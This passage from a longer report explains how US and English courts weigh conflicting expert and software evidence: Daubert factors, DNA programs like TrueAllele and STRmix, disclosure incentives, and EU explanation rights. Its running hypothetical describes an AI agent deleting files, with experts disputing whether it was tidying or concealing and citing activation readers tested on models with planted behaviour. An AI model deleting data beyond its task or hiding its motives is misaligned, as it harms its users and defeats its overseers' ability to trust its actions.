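Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert in a US federal court must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Judges assess reliability using factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Some states use the older *Frye* test, under which judges consider only general acceptance (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, 2022).

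A recent appeal shows how judges apply the factors to software. A police laboratory could not say whether Hunter Anderson's DNA was on a gun. The program TrueAllele then calculated that the DNA mixture was 11.5 trillion times as likely if Anderson had contributed to it as if someone else had. Writing for the Third Circuit appeals court, Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, agreed with the trial judge that this evidence was reliable enough for a jury. The table sets that reasoning beside the log-file experts' methods:

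| Factor | TrueAllele in *Anderson* | An attribution that changes with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Laboratories can mix DNA from known people and check the program's answer | Analysts can rerun the agent. "Removing both sentences reduces deletions" is a prediction they can test, but "this sentence contributed 5 points" is only the result of a calculation |
| Error rate | 0.005% false positives in one study | Usually unknown, and rates from test models may not hold for the real agent |
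| Standards | Validation guidelines from 2015 and 2020 | Proposed checklists, but no agreed method or baseline |
| Peer review | Eight peer-reviewed validation studies | Many papers, including several showing that explanations change with the settings |
| General acceptance | Accepted in forensic DNA identification | Widely used, but users disagree about which method to trust |

The error rate is probably the hardest factor for either expert to satisfy. General acceptance depends on which field the judge considers relevant. Anderson argued that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept TrueAllele, but Bove held that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. An expert who uses SHAP could likewise point to the many data scientists who rely on it, and the other side could point to the researchers who study when it fails.

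These factors are only guideposts, and an expert "does not have to be right", as Bove puts it. Rule 702 excludes unreliable methods but doesn't determine which of two reliable methods is right. A judge could therefore find both log-file experts reliable and let the jury hear both.

A judge could still exclude an expert for how they used a method. TrueAllele's analysts choose how many people contributed to a mixture and how often to run the program. Bove did not consider this discretion disqualifying, partly because the defence could test whether it changed the result. The log-file experts' discretion matters more, since changing the baseline alone changes the result for the first cleanup sentence from 5 points to 0. Under the official note to the 2000 version of Rule 702, a judge may also consider whether the expert has adequately accounted for obvious alternative explanations and whether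 they developed the opinion expressly for the trial. An expert who can produce a dated plan and a method log has good answers on both points.

The judge also has to ask whether each method answers the legal question. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, which is what removing one item measures. This test fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house, for example, the test would excuse whoever started each one, so American courts often treat both as causes. The two cleanup sentences resemble the two fires. The contractor's expert has applied the usual test correctly, but the court may decide not to use it here. The 5 points out of 14 reported by the company's expert are a share of a score, which no rule of law treats as a share of the blame.

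### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI system, but it doesn't clearly cover a party that offers the system's output without an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment, which would hold such output to the same reliability requirements. According to Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. Comments had been mixed, with many people objecting that the term "machine-generated" was too broad and some seeing no problem to solve yet. Critics also feared that the cost of technical experts would favour richer litigants, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

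The committee rewrote the draft and took it to a panel of experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a law firm's account, says the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software. It reports no decision on the rule. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away.

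The committee's rewritten draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how an AI system reliably produced the evidence. The draft note says that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not proved it reliable. The party could overcome this with other evidence, such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

The rule was meant for evidence like a printout of the word "concealment" from activation reader A, handed to a jury by a technician without explanation. If an expert explained the output, Rule 702 would apply instead. In both cases, validation studies are a better basis for admission than a persuasive account of how the system works, because a party that had to explain its system could choose the explanation that made it look most sensible, and a judge would have trouble noticing.

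### The range of opinion in England and Wales

In England and Wales, when there is a range of opinion on a matter, an expert's report must summarise the range and give reasons for the expert's own opinion. Practice Direction 35 imposes this duty in civil cases, and the Criminal Procedure Rules impose it in criminal cases. In both, the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that is paying. Under guidance for criminal judges, they should also consider where in the range the expert's opinion lies and whether the expert has properly explained the preference for it.

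To comply, the contractor's expert could write:

> Removing the first cleanup sentence does not change the deletion score. Other experts would use Shapley values, which give the sentence 5 points out of 14, because they also count prompts in which the second cleanup sentence is absent. I prefer removal because I was asked whether the deletion would have been less likely without my client's sentence. My method does not test whether the sentence was enough on its own to raise the score.

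The rules refer to a range of *opinion*. If other qualified people would use a different method and reach a different conclusion, an expert would have only a weak argument that the difference is one of method and not of opinion. A more serious limit of the rules is that an expert can summarise other views without running the other methods, so the court may learn that Shapley values exist but not what they show in this case.

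English judges can also order the experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. For the log-file case, it could look like this (the statement is invented):

| Part | Joint statement |
|---|---|
| Agreed | Both experts explain the same deletion score, and each accepts the other's arithmetic. Removing either cleanup sentence alone changes nothing. Removing both lowers the score from 14 to 4. |
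| Disagreed | Whether the first cleanup sentence was a cause of the deletion. |
| Contractor's expert | It was not, because the score would have been the same without it. |
| Company's expert | It was, because it was enough to add 10 points on its own. The contractor's argument would also excuse the second sentence, and then neither would be a cause. |
| Further tests | None would help. The court has to decide which comparison the law requires. |

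The joint statement reduces the two experts' apparently technical dispute to a point of law that a judge is qualified to decide. If the experts had instead disagreed about "tidying" and "concealment", the last row would list the experiment with the recorded mistakes, and the judge could ask why nobody had run it.

US federal rules impose no general duty on experts to summarise the range of opinion. In civil cases, an expert hired to testify must disclose their opinions, the reasons for them and the facts or data they considered. Such an expert can therefore write a complete report about removal and leave the other side to bring up Shapley values.

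### Two DNA programs and one drug package

The closest precedent for a conflict between methods comes from a federal drug case in California. Two people's DNA was mixed on a package of drugs, and two programs assessed whether the defendant was one of them. Both programs calculate a likelihood ratio, the measure also used for the activation readers. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed, while TrueAllele gave a ratio of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of his having contributed, depending on the population used for comparison.

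Both programs' results favored exclusion, so a report that gave only their direction would show no conflict. But the strength of the results can matter when there is other evidence. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was in the mixture. STRmix's result would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, or a probability of 81%. TrueAllele's lowest result would instead reduce the probability to less than 1 in 10,000.

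Thompson compared the programs at each place on the genome that they examined, and traced the gap to small differences in modelling, in the estimated share of DNA from each person and in the analytical threshold. A laboratory instrument reads a sample as a series of peaks, and a low peak may be real DNA or noise. STRmix ignores peaks below the analytical threshold, a height that the laboratory sets. TrueAllele has no such threshold, but at some places it assigned ratios by a procedure that Thompson calls ad hoc. Thompson concludes that such results rest on many contestable assumptions.

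The president of TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, and two colleagues blamed the input data. In their *Commentary on* Thompson's study, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) report rerunning STRmix with different thresholds, measured in units of fluorescence (rfu):

| Program and threshold | Peaks used | Ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 rfu (the original result) | 24 | 24 |
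| STRmix, 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele, no threshold | 210 | 1.2 million |

They conclude that, with more data, STRmix gives about the same answer as TrueAllele. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, agree that the outputs become more similar when the inputs do. One of them, John Buckleton, helped develop STRmix, so people connected with both programs accept this part of the explanation.

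The table supports it, but not the simpler claim by Perlin and colleagues that more data yielded more information. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and made the ratio about six times smaller. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, so tracing the gap to it doesn't remove the uncertainty. The jury would want to know whether the defendant's DNA was in the mixture, and they learn little about the strength of the evidence from a ratio that can be 3 or 30 million depending on a laboratory setting.

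These programs don't always conflict. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that for mixtures, STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other. In *Anderson*, five other programs gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. The drug package held very little DNA, so the assumptions could affect the answer more.

With another low-level sample, the threshold changed the direction of the result as well as its size. Cybergenetics' *When choosing DNA data changes the answer* (2024) describes the New York murder case against Oral Hillary, in which STRmix linked the defendant to the sample at a threshold of 50 rfu and excluded him at 30. Cybergenetics competes with STRmix and worked on the case, so its account is not neutral.

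### How courts dealt with the DNA conflicts

In the drug case, the DNA evidence helped the defendant, and the prosecution asked for a *Daubert* hearing to keep it out. Perlin and colleagues report that the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence and offered a plea agreement, which the court accepted. The case never reached trial, so no judge or jury had to decide which ratio was right.

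In the Hillary case, the judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use. The judge did not decide which program or threshold to believe, and later acquitted Hillary.

Another trial judge went further and appointed two independent experts. According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Daniel Gissantaner*, STRmix had given a ratio of 49 million for a person who contributed about 7% of a DNA mixture, the equivalent of eight or nine cells. The judge excluded the result. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit held in 2021 that STRmix was reliable under *Daubert*, and Bove largely followed that decision in *Anderson*.

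Bove treated the similar results from the five other programs as part of the evidence that TrueAllele had been tested. Lawyers can argue that if agreement between programs supports reliability, a large disagreement on the same sample should count against it, at least for samples of that kind. The opinion doesn't address this argument, because the programs agreed. Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself.

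Courts have therefore mostly assessed one program at a time and left any conflict to cross-examination or plea bargaining. A judge with two conflicting interpretability experts may well do the same. But the case for admitting interpretability evidence is weaker than the case for DNA software. Laboratories can test DNA software on mixtures made from known people, while nobody has a comparable supply of real agents with known motives. Thompson wants laboratories to validate DNA programs on samples that closely resemble the evidence in the case. The same requirement would exclude most activation readers from a dispute about an agent's motives, since their record comes from tests on models with planted behaviour.

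### What each side has reason to leave out

Each side in a lawsuit can hire an expert whose method suits it. Suppose one side wants the early-layer answer from Mahale's circuit study, the other wants the late-layer one, and each tries five specifications chosen at random from those that gave an answer. The first side has a 93% chance of finding its answer and the second an 81% chance. There is a 75% chance that both succeed, in which case the court hears two experts with defensible but contradictory analyses. The court would not learn from them how common either answer was across the specifications.

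Commentators on a conflict have interests too. The developers of both DNA programs did, and Thompson, according to Cybergenetics, was the prosecutor's expert in the drug case. Readers should know about these interests, though they don't make any of the analyses wrong.

In US federal civil cases, either side can usually withhold the findings of an expert it consulted but won't call as a witness. The company could hire four consultants, give each a different method, and call only the one who blamed the contractor. An expert who testifies has to disclose the data they considered, so the company's lawyers have a reason not to show that expert the other three results.

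The Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defence, but defendants have no equivalent duty to reveal tests that suggest they are guilty. If a government expert ran three attribution methods and the results of one cleared the defendant, the prosecution would probably have to disclose those results. Bove relied partly on the prosecution's disclosure duties when rejecting Anderson's demand for TrueAllele's source code.

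English law also protects reports that a party obtained for litigation and decided not to use. However, a party in a civil case needs the court's permission to rely on an expert. In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a judge can make a party disclose its first expert's report as a condition of switching to a second expert. This makes it harder to replace an expert because of an unwelcome result, but it wouldn't reveal whether an expert had privately tried several methods before writing the only report.

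Without this protection, lawyers would commission fewer tests, because any result could be used against the side that paid for it, and some facts would never come out. Courts are unlikely to drop the protection for interpretability evidence. But records that a company keeps as part of its ordinary engineering work generally don't get the same protection as tests that its lawyers order for a lawsuit. A method log that starts on the day of the incident is therefore more likely to reach the court. This also gives a cautious company a reason to put its lawyers in charge of the investigation from the beginning.

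An expert can still disclose the limits of what they know by listing every method they ran and stating whether the lawyers chose the method. The report can also say whether the expert knows of other tests, without revealing protected results. In cross-examination, "Which methods did you try before this one?" is a better question than "Is your method reliable?", because an expert can often honestly answer yes to the second.

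### Neutral experts, agreed tests and access

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert whom neither side chose, and English civil courts can order the parties to share one. Either arrangement removes the incentive to please a client, but a neutral expert still has to pick a method and may have a favourite. If the judge in the log-file case appointed an expert who always used single removals, the appointment would settle the technical argument in the contractor's favour. The judge should give the expert the legal question, ask them to use every defensible method that addresses it, and require a method log.

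Another remedy is for the two sides to agree on a protocol before anyone runs a test. It would have the same entries as the analysts' plan for the log-file case, and a third party would run it. It is best to agree while neither side knows which answer each method gives, because both then have a reason to want a fair test. Later, whoever expects to lose will refuse. The company has the agent and may already have run the proposed tests, so the contractor should ask it to say whether it has, and should also ask for new test prompts. Even a precise protocol can specify the wrong comparison, so the parties should first settle the legal question or agree to report the results for each possible answer to it.

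For criminal cases, Abebe and colleagues propose giving the defence the means to test the software, an approach they call robust adversarial testing. The defence chooses a family of inputs that matter in its case, such as mixtures with as little DNA as the sample in evidence. It also chooses what to measure, such as how often the program wrongly includes an innocent person. They argue that reading source code is no substitute, because it can reveal a programming mistake but not how often the program gets the answer wrong. Existing validation studies are not a substitute either, because the head of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, co-wrote seven of the eight TrueAllele studies that Abebe and colleagues examined and advised on the other.

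The defence in *Anderson* received some of this access. It could use a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others, and it saw a log of changes to the source code. Bove held that this was enough without the code itself. In the log-file case, the equivalent would be letting the contractor's expert run the same version of the agent on prompts the expert chooses. The contractor could then check whether the agent also deletes files when the disk is full and nobody has asked for cleanup, which a printout of the company's Shapley values would not allow.

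Adversarial testing can also be biased by selection, because a defence expert can search for the inputs that make a program look worst. Abebe and colleagues reduce this risk by having the defence measure performance over a whole family of inputs, so that one odd failure has little effect on the result. Judges should still ask how many families the expert tried. Some bias towards the defence is acceptable in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case, but in a dispute between two companies both should have the same access and disclose the same records.

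Using that access also takes time and skill. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites research in which public defenders struggled to challenge forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance. It also cites studies in which judges did not find standard counterfactual explanations intuitive. Many defendants never use the access they get. Anderson and the defendant in the drug case both pleaded guilty. Abebe and colleagues therefore argue that lawyers should start testing the software during plea negotiations, when its result may already be deciding the outcome.

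Cybergenetics proposes a simpler remedy for DNA evidence: showing the court the results across a range of thresholds. This sensitivity analysis would have exposed the gap in the drug case. The proposal also suits Cybergenetics, because its own program, TrueAllele, has no threshold to vary. A fair version would vary TrueAllele's settings too, including the assumed number of contributors. For interpretability evidence, each expert could report how their answer changes with the baseline and the method. A judge could already ask for this under Rule 702 as evidence that the expert applied the method reliably.

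### What an affected person has a right to know

Someone refused a loan usually needs an explanation before deciding whether to go to court. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to one when an organisation bases a decision about them on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It depends on the Act's high-risk category, so few people are likely to benefit until the delayed duties for those systems begin.

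The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might comply by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

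Neither Article 86 nor the ruling expressly requires an organisation to tell people that other explanations exist. The court suggested using a counterfactual explanation, and a lender can often choose among several. In the earlier loan example, the lender could give the woman a true and simple explanation without telling her that a man on €28,000 would have got the loan. Article 86's phrase "main elements" leaves a similar choice, because attribution methods can disagree about which elements those are.

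The best argument for a duty to say more is that the court tied the right to people's ability to challenge a decision, and an applicant can't challenge discrimination that the explanation conceals. Mansi and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to give useful explanations to the people they make decisions about, so a court that left the choice entirely to the lender would be trusting the party with the most to hide. But the GDPR also requires information to be concise, and a letter with 24 specifications wouldn't help the applicant. The lender could meet both concerns by giving one main explanation, saying that other changes would also have reversed the decision, and listing any of those changes that involve a protected characteristic such as sex. No court has yet said that the law requires this.

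Until one does, applicants can ask narrower questions. The woman in the example could ask whether the lender would have accepted her at €28,000, and whether it would have accepted a man with the same record. Both questions are about how a change in her data would have affected the result, which is the kind of information the court suggested a company could provide.
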